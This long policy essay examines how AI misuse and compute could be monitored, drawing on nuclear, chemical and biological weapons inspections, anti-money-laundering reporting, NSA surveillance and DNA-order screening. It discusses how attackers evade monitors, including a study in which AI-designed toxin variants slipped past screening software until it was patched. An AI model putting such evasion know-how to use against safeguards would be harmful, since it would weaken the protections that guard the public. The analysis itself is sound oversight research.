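Threat reports describe the users a company caught, so readers can't calculate its detection rate from them without knowing how many it missed. The 832 banned accounts could be responsible for nearly all of the serious cyber misuse on Claude or a small part of it. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report, so they aren't a fair sample even of the misuse it found. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the attackers who remained may have been better at hiding.

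To estimate how many malicious accounts they miss, companies could borrow a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose classifiers flag 60 malicious accounts, investigators working separately find 40, and 24 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers caught 24 of the investigators' 40, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all malicious accounts, there would be about 100 in total. The two methods together found 76, so both missed about 24. The true number missed would probably be higher, because users who hide well from classifiers are likely to hide well from investigators too.

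A more direct test would be to hire people to attempt misuse without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 95 of 100 attempts, its true detection rate against similar attempts would probably be between 89% and 98%. The test would have to include attempts that involve little activity. Sustained activity exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, but someone who needs only a few answers for a biological attack could ask for them over several months, from different accounts and at different companies.

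## How well have weapons inspections worked?

The record of weapons inspections goes back more than fifty years. Unlike AI companies' threat reports, it includes violations that the monitors missed, because wars, defectors and changes of government later exposed several secret programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the nuclear part of this record and found that the strongest system for each type of agreement had no known major failure, but that weaker predecessors had failed repeatedly. The review was written before inspections in Iran broke down.

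### Counting nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, though they may have nuclear power. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check the declarations. These checks are called safeguards, and they rest on material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a plant, over a set period,

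material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero even when no one has diverted any material, because some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to decide whether a gap is large enough to suggest diversion.

Inspectors judge gaps against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the natural 0.7%. Critics cited by Baker think a bomb could take only an eighth to a half as much material.

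Inspectors also have to find a diversion soon enough. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a goal of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. These goals roughly follow the time a country would need to make the material into bomb parts, but plutonium metal takes only 7 to 10 days to convert. A country could therefore have the parts ready before an inspection that met the one-month goal, although it would still have to assemble the bomb.

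The same glossary gives 90% as the standard for a "high" probability of detecting missing material, and 5% or less as the usual false-alarm rate. A 5% rate is tolerable here because inspectors can recount the stock, and there are few enough plants for them to do so.

Accounting is hardest for powders and liquids. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measures it to within 1%. The error could be as large as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are easier to account for because they resemble what the IAEA calls "items", such as fuel assemblies, which inspectors can identify and count one by one.

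Baker knows of no country that has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the NPT's standard safeguards. The countries that cheated mostly built secret facilities instead, as one would expect if violators choose the route least likely to be detected.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. The standard safeguards agreement gave inspectors very little power to investigate undeclared sites. According to experts whom Baker cites, its negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could master the technology. The negotiators also thought that governments would not accept inspectors with wide rights of access.

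Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was discovered only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers. The inspectors still depended on other governments to know where to look. The IAEA recalled in 1992 that the little information available "lay with national sources", which passed on sanitised versions of it.

Getting into the right building wasn't always enough either. Former inspectors describe a visit to a site called Tarmiya in recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The visiting group reported a chemical plant unrelated to nuclear work. A veteran of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, then studied their photographs. Tarmiya turned out to be a plant for enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and that most experts considered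 obsolete. AI inspection teams might similarly need people who have built large clusters.

In July 1991, after the first inspections, Iraq's foreign minister described to the UN what he called a "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. By December 1998, when the inspectors withdrew ahead of expected military action, the IAEA had dismantled the nuclear weapons programme and pieced together its history. These inspections succeeded where ordinary safeguards had failed, but they relied on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. Few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

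Outside intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 the American and British governments asserted that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors returned that November and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the two governments invaded in March 2003, partly because of the false alarm. The inspectors were right, as no such programme turned up after the invasion.

### North Korea's plutonium

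North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors checked this by taking samples. Plutonium changes composition at a known rate as it decays, so a sample can reveal when the plutonium was separated. The results indicated several operations, and more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production the following year, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

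Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test. The eight-year freeze probably delayed the bomb, but other governments never found a response that prevented it, so faster detection would have made little difference.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA began checking whether a country's declarations were complete as well as accurate. A 2004 article in the IAEA's own bulletin described the failure to look for deliberate deception as "the mistake of the whole community".

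The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must declare more, including uranium mines, some research, and factories that make centrifuges, the machines most often used to enrich uranium. Baker explains that inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country, with some exceptions. Dust on a wall can contain particles of processed uranium years after the equipment has gone.

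Baker found no major failure among countries that had accepted both agreements, but described the Protocol as nearly untested because Iran was the only country known to have pursued weapons while applying it. Evaluations are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still checking 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements for undeclared material or activities.

The text of the Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and then each country had to accept it separately. That is a bad precedent for AI, where governments might get only about two years' warning. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can quickly extend.

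By one count that Baker cites, seven countries have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT without being entitled to them. Only North Korea succeeded, and it did so after leaving the treaty. This is a good record for the treaty, but it isn't all due to inspections. War ended Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that the site had "very likely" been a reactor.

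### Iran before the strikes

In Iran, inspectors found violations but gradually lost access. They took samples at suspected sites, partly on tips from other governments, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. By May 2025 the IAEA had investigated four undeclared locations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations but no evidence of a current illicit nuclear programme.

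Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under a 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made and still has. Even if inspectors returned and counted every centrifuge they could find, they wouldn't know how many Iran had built and hidden while the cameras were gone.

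A similar gap in monitoring AI chips would be easier to fill if a foreign company had made the chips, because its sales records would provide an independent count. Chips that China makes for itself would have no such outside record, as is the case with Iran's centrifuges.

Iran also responded to criticism by expanding its programme. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that after the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%.

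On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance, for the first time in nearly two decades according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

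### What inspectors can see in Iran now

Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025. It agreed on procedures for new inspections in September but cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that by June, inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They could not establish how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped.

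The most worrying material is uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of it just before the first strikes, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is why Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where material is. By December, inspectors had gone almost 18 months without checking material they would normally aim to check every month.

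Satellite images give inspectors limited information. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying. In November the agency reported that it still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

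The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran that month of "stonewalling" and said nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. Iran had told member states in a statement the day before that there was no guarantee the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would not use the inspectors' findings for further attacks.

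Iran has obvious reasons to avoid inspection, but its objection is hard to dismiss because the attackers bombed sites it had declared. An AI treaty could face the same objection, since a register of data centres would show attackers where to strike. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information about a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so it probably set back production. It also left the outside world knowing much less about the uranium Iran had already enriched. Whether the bombing was worthwhile depends on what has happened to that uranium since.

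### Listening for nuclear tests

A network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions. Some record vibrations in the ground or sound in the oceans and the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Analysts locate the source of the waves by comparing when they reach different stations. Baker puts the cost of verification at about $100 million in 2020, enough to buy about 3,300 AI chips at $30,000 each.

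The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, between 2006 and 2017. It found the first even though that explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton and the network was unfinished. Six cases can't prove that the network is nearly perfect, because one that detected only 61% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

North Korea also announced its tests, but a country trying to hide one might set off a very small device inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the vibrations. Analysts still disagree about whether the 1979 Vela incident was a secret test, but it happened before the monitoring network existed.

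Detection didn't stop North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. North Korea had never signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty is not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, and its provisions for on-site inspections therefore have no legal effect. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the tests, but North Korea continued testing.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

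The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons and has its own inspectorate, the OPCW in The Hague. Countries declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the inspectors' supervision. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This is probably the most successful disarmament programme in history, at least for declared weapons.

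Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under heavy international pressure, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

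The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities agreed to cooperate with inspectors. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the old programme. Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, but they couldn't find out what was missing until the government changed.

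The convention allows a member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member requested one in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared the political cost of an inspection that found nothing, or that the other country would request one in return. A right to inspect undeclared data centres might go unused for the same reasons.

Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which is legal to own because industry and water companies need it. Destroying stockpiles can't remove a weapon made from such a common chemical. Small-scale AI computing poses a similar problem.

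### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation whose laboratories also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but outside scientists couldn't investigate at the site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

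The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders pressed the Soviet government privately, and inspectors from both countries visited some of the programme's laboratories in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year. By then it had involved tens of thousands of people and had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years.

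Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. The first objection is serious, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and it can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample.

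UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme by tracking an ingredient it needed. The programme would have been very hard to recognise from its laboratories alone, but the inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq couldn't account for much of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

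### Comparing uranium with chips and weights

Inspections have tended to work when the weapon required a scarce material, the activity gave off a distinctive signal, inspectors could enter undeclared sites, and someone outside could tell them where to look. They prevented a weapon only if governments also responded effectively. AI chips offer inspectors some of these advantages, and model weights offer very few.

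| What helps inspectors | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Hard to produce, and a bomb always needs several kilograms | Few manufacturers, but developers need fewer chips each year for the same capability | Anyone with a copy can make more |
| Distinctive signal | Radioactive traces last for years, and explosions shake the ground | Power use and heat, which ordinary computing also produces | Little or none while the file is in storage |
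| Access to undeclared sites | Possible under the Additional Protocol | No international treaty provides it | Possible in principle, but a search can miss a portable drive |
| Outside intelligence | Exposed several secret programmes | Satellites, sales records and staff could help | Mostly depends on insiders or intercepted messages |
| Time to respond | Weeks to years | Weeks to months for a large training run | Possibly none once a thief has a copy |

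Inspectors could define a significant quantity for chips. If they check a country's chips at regular intervals, the number that matters is how many could complete a forbidden training run between two checks:

significant quantity = FLOP in the training run / (FLOP per chip per hour × hours between checks).

If inspectors check monthly, a "significant quantity" of chips is about 9,500 H100s running at 40% of full speed, which is enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run between checks. The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China would amount to about 47 significant quantities.

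The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls. If training became three times as efficient each year, the significant quantity would drop from 9,500 chips to about 1,100 in two years. If the same were true of plutonium, the 8 kg limit would fall below 300 grams in three years.

Chips also retain much less evidence of past use than nuclear material does. North Korea's plutonium contained evidence of its own history, and dust revealed past nuclear work in Iran. Once an operator deletes the files from a training run, an ordinary chip holds no comparable residue that would let inspectors reconstruct the run. They would need meters or secure logs that were already in place during training.

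Danger is also harder to measure in AI than in nuclear material. A laboratory can determine how enriched a uranium sample is, and rival governments can repeat the test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no equivalent method for detecting AI's potential harm in advance. Inspectors might therefore agree on how much compute a country had used but still disagree about whether the resulting model was dangerous.

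Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about agreements that limit large-scale training. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, provided that smaller sites don't offer a loophole. Countries have also protected secrets during inspections. American and Russian missile treaties let inspectors count warheads under covers that hid their design. In a report that Baker quotes, the IAEA said it had no substantiated case of confidential safeguards information leaking since 1970.

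This optimism depends on methods for checking chips without exposing what the chips are processing, and those methods are still immature. A leak could also be worse than in a weapons inspection, because an inspection device that leaked a model's weights would give away the model itself, while an inspector who sees a covered warhead can't carry it away.

Governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because the NPT offered them help with nuclear power in return. Ansari quotes a description of America's export restrictions as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. But the restrictions deny chips to China without its consent, so they give it little reason to let inspectors in. An AI treaty would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to chips or to the benefits of advanced models.

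Material accounting can't protect model weights, because it detects theft by finding that something is missing, and a company still has the whole file after someone copies it. Weights are more like a bacterial culture than plutonium, since a thief can grow as much as they want from a tiny sample. The case of the growth medium in Iraq suggests watching for what a thief would need next, and anyone using stolen weights on a large scale would need chips.

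## How well has monitoring of money, communications and DNA orders worked?

Weapons inspectors check on about 200 governments, while cloud and AI companies have to find a few dangerous customers among a great many harmless ones. Banks, intelligence agencies and companies that make DNA to order have tried something similar, with very different results.

### What banks report

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend them safely. Governments can't examine every payment themselves, so they make banks look for suspicious ones and report them to a national agency.

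For decades American banks have had to file a threshold report on any cash transaction above $10,000, whoever the customer is. They also file a suspicious-activity report when they judge that a payment has no obvious lawful purpose or doesn't fit what they know about the customer. The usual minimum for these reports is $5,000, and the bank must not tell the customer that it has filed one.

American law makes it a crime to split cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, even if the money was obtained legally. A law on compute could also make it a crime for customers to split their orders of chip time to stay below a reporting threshold.

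Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious-activity reports, because a bank that fails to report a criminal may have to pay a large fine but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer. Since launderers are also rare among bank customers, investigators can expect mostly false alarms.

### How much criminal money the system catches

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering controls reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year. By the same figures, banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted, and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

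An earlier report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), *Illicit money* (2011), reached a similar conclusion. It estimates that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, about 2.7% of the world's output, and that authorities were seizing or freezing less than 1% of illicit flows. UN News (2011) reports the share as "much less than one per cent".

All these figures are rough, because criminals hide the money and governments keep poor records of what they seize. Pol concedes in the abstract that the data are poorly validated. The International Monetary Fund's range for laundering, 2% to 5% of world output, would have meant $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion in 2009. At a UN meeting in 2023, summarised in CND Blog's *CND thematic discussions session 4* (2023), a speaker said that 22 countries had tried a method for estimating their illicit flows by the end of 2022, and that reporting on the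 value of confiscated assets was still rather low. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise data, because Pol's estimate would have to be a hundred times too low for the true interception rate to be 10%.

Defenders of the system can reply that seizures are the wrong measure because they don't capture its other benefits. The laws may put some people off profitable crimes and force others to use slower or more expensive ways of hiding money. Bank records also help convict people who have already spent the proceeds.

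This defence is reasonable in principle, but researchers have found little evidence for it. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence and found none that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries failed to carry out important parts of the rules they had pressed poorer countries to adopt. The UN speaker in 2023 listed the banking system among the popular ways to launder money, which would be surprising if bank monitoring deterred many criminals.

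Anti-money-laundering laws could still have a deterrent effect that the research doesn't detect. Most countries have adopted similar laws, which leaves few places without them for comparison. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) also finds effectiveness hard to measure, but it calls the system expensive and "far from effective" and proposes ways to improve it rather than abolish it.

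The inspection-game formula implies that if criminals were caught as rarely as their money is, about one time in a thousand, only a penalty roughly a thousand times the gain would deter them. The real chance of conviction is probably higher, since police have other ways to catch criminals. In that case, though, much of the deterrence comes from ordinary policing rather than from banks' reports.

### Bulk telephone records

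After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The government later justified the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law.

An analyst would start with a number linked to a suspected terrorist, then look up its contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would bring in about 420,000 numbers, nearly all belonging to people with no connection to terrorism.

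The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the programme in January 2014. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes the board, which Medine chaired, as an independent executive-branch agency meant to balance counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. Its members received classified briefings and documents and examined a handful of investigations in detail. According to Courthouse News, they found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The board recommended ending the programme.

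The finding is fairly strong evidence, because intelligence officials wanted to keep the programme and had good reason to show the board their best examples. A separate review group appointed by President Obama had reached a similar view the month before, concluding that investigators could readily have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary orders for particular numbers.

Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, published dissents, which Free Government Information lists alongside the report. Brand argued that a preventive programme shouldn't need to have stopped an unknown plot to prove its worth. This objection is serious when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, because a good monitoring system could run for years with nothing to catch. But the board had applied a less demanding test, which was whether the programme had made a clear difference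 to at least one counterterrorism investigation. Such investigations are common, so a useful programme should have passed.

The records sometimes helped officials establish that a foreign plot had no American link, but the board's majority doubted that this justified collecting everyone's records.

In 2015, Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request only those connected to an approved target. It also produced very little. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports using these records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other contributed to the programme's only significant investigation. The narrower collection reduced the intrusion,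 but investigators still learned little from call records that they couldn't learn elsewhere.

### Targeted surveillance under Section 702

The same board reached a very different verdict on a second programme. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications companies to help it obtain the calls, emails and other messages of particular foreigners outside the United States. The programme is large, but officials must choose a target before they collect anything, and they get the content of the messages.

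In July 2014 the board judged Section 702 surveillance valuable after reviewing about 50 counterterrorism cases. In about 30 of them, information from the programme first alerted the authorities to an unknown suspect or plot. The government chose the cases, so they aren't evidence of how often the surveillance fails. But they do show that it sometimes works, which officials had been unable to show for the bulk collection of phone records.

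The board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023. According to Lawfare, all five members wanted Congress to renew it because of its value to national security, but with major reforms. They split three to two over the report. The database can include messages from Americans who communicate with a foreign target, and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages. CyberScoop reports that the two Republican members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, called this requirement "contrary to the evidence".

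The FBI made close to 5 million such searches between 2019 and 2022, or about 3,400 a day. In passages quoted by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, the board complained that the government had given little justification for them. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the board's chair, said that officials could, by contrast, easily show the value of the programme as a whole.

The dissenters could reasonably answer that a search may be useful even if it only rules someone out, and that waiting for a court takes time. But the government had four years of searches from which to find good examples. Section 702 seems to be valuable mostly for following foreigners whom there was already reason to suspect, so that value doesn't automatically extend to every later use of the database.

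### Who screens DNA orders

Biologists can order genes from companies that build DNA from a written sequence. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which made it obvious that someone might misuse such services. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups took the first steps to prevent this and developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily.

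Screening software compares each DNA order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If an order matches, staff can check who the customer is and what the work is for before they fill the order, refuse it or contact the police. Governments mostly list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, not by sequence, so someone has to compile the database. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, took on part of this work, and that a body it spun off in 2025 is now drawing up a shared list.

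The software that screens DNA orders does well on known sequences. The US standards agency NIST sent its developers a test set without telling them which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. When the tools gave different results, it was often because their developers had defined "sequence of concern" differently.

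Until recently, the main weakness was that companies didn't have to use any of this software. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

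The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who pay with private money. A supplier may choose to screen all its customers, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole American market. Major DNA manufacturers support such a law, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support it, and signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

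Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own screening measures. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

These gaps matter because an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and enough secrecy about the rest that an attacker can't easily tell which ones might let an order through. If exactly 80% screened, an attacker choosing at random would have a one-in-five chance of picking a provider that didn't, but an attacker who knew which providers didn't screen could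 order directly from one of them.

### Testing and repairing the software

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* of how well screening software detects hazardous proteins designed by AI. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they generated 76,080 sequences for variants of 72 hazardous proteins, mostly toxins, and gave them to four developers of screening software. The software flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants.

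One DNA-screening tool initially flagged only about 23% of the AI-designed toxin variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that average detection rose to 72% after most of the developers updated their software. Other accounts, including Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, report that only about 3% were missed after the update. The figures probably differ because the 72% covers every variant, including many that might not work as toxins, while the 3% covers only those the researchers considered most dangerous.

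Nobody made any of the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the project in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) but asked what other vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. The study measured how well the repaired tools handled a problem their developers already knew about, so it doesn't show what else they might miss. Workload detectors for AI chips had the same limitation, and often did worse on unfamiliar disguises.

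Even so, the researchers' handling of the repair is encouraging. Horvitz and Wittmann started looking for the weakness in autumn 2023, confidentially warned the industry consortium and federal experts, and published only after the developers had written their updates. They also left the most sensitive data out of the paper. Scientists who want it must apply to an independent body, which decides whether they have a legitimate need.

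Nobody knows how often screening software has stopped an attacker. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, according to James Diggans, its head of biosecurity. He thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. That is plausible, but the referral count can't establish it, because it excludes any orders that the software missed or that went to a supplier with no screening. A state could also make its own DNA. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, warned after the study that too much attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes.

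### What carries over to chips and models

Comparing the phone records programme with Section 702 suggests that targeted monitoring works better, but DNA companies screen every order and their system looks promising. This may be because the screening software only has to check whether an order resembles something on a list, whereas the NSA had no comparable way to recognise a terrorist from a pattern of calls.

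Counting a customer's chip-hours is closer to DNA screening, because the cloud company only has to compare a number with a threshold. Looking for bad intentions in chatbot conversations is more like a bank's search for suspicious payments. AI companies can narrow the search by starting from leads, such as a stolen access key or an account linked to a known group, and they can use classifiers for a few well-defined dangers. Keeping everyone's conversations in case they prove useful later would be harder to justify on this record.

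Monitoring also tends to be easier when fewer companies control access. A few developers supply much of the world's DNA-screening software, so their updates could improve checks at many companies at once. Banking regulators have to supervise thousands of institutions, and criminals can avoid banks by using cash. Rented compute should be easier to monitor than money because a handful of companies own most of the large sites. Open-weight models are more like cash, since people can use them without going through a company that would file a report.

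DNA regulators face a similar problem with benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a useful precedent for chips that need permission to run, but the policy applies only to federally funded buyers, and nobody yet knows how well the controls will withstand tampering. The rule may also be easier to enforce than a similar rule for chips, which would have to recognise dangerous computations rather than dangerous DNA sequences.

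Governments also need enough staff to read the reports. A government that received a million reports a year from AI companies would need nearly 600 people to spend an hour on each. The EU's model-evaluation unit has 36. A rule that covered only customers training very large models might produce a few dozen reports a year, which a unit of that size could investigate properly.

DNA screening could flood officials with false alarms, as bank reporting has. Twist's own staff examined the handful of cases it referred. Under the new policy, screening systems will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and most of those orders will come from legitimate researchers. An AI regime could avoid this problem by having companies investigate routine cases first and report only those they can't explain. Companies would report emergencies immediately.

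Regular testing would help show whether this monitoring works. NIST plans to have testers pose as attackers and order from DNA suppliers, so officials will know how many dangerous orders got through. Banking regulators have no such figure for the whole financial system, which is partly why economists still argue about deterrence after decades of reports. Governments could test cloud companies similarly, by sending fake customers with invented owners and counting how many get access to a large cluster.

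## Who would run the monitoring, and would anyone act on an alarm?

Someone would have to send those fake customers, and someone with legal powers would have to act on the results. Monitoring needs an authority that can demand records and enter sites, inspectors who understand large computing clusters, a safe way for employees to report wrongdoing, a clear definition of a violation, and the power to stop a training run. For chips, BIS comes closest to being such an authority. It has enforced American export controls on AI chips since 2022, and its recent history suggests that acting on an alarm can be harder than raising one.

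### The agency that polices chip exports

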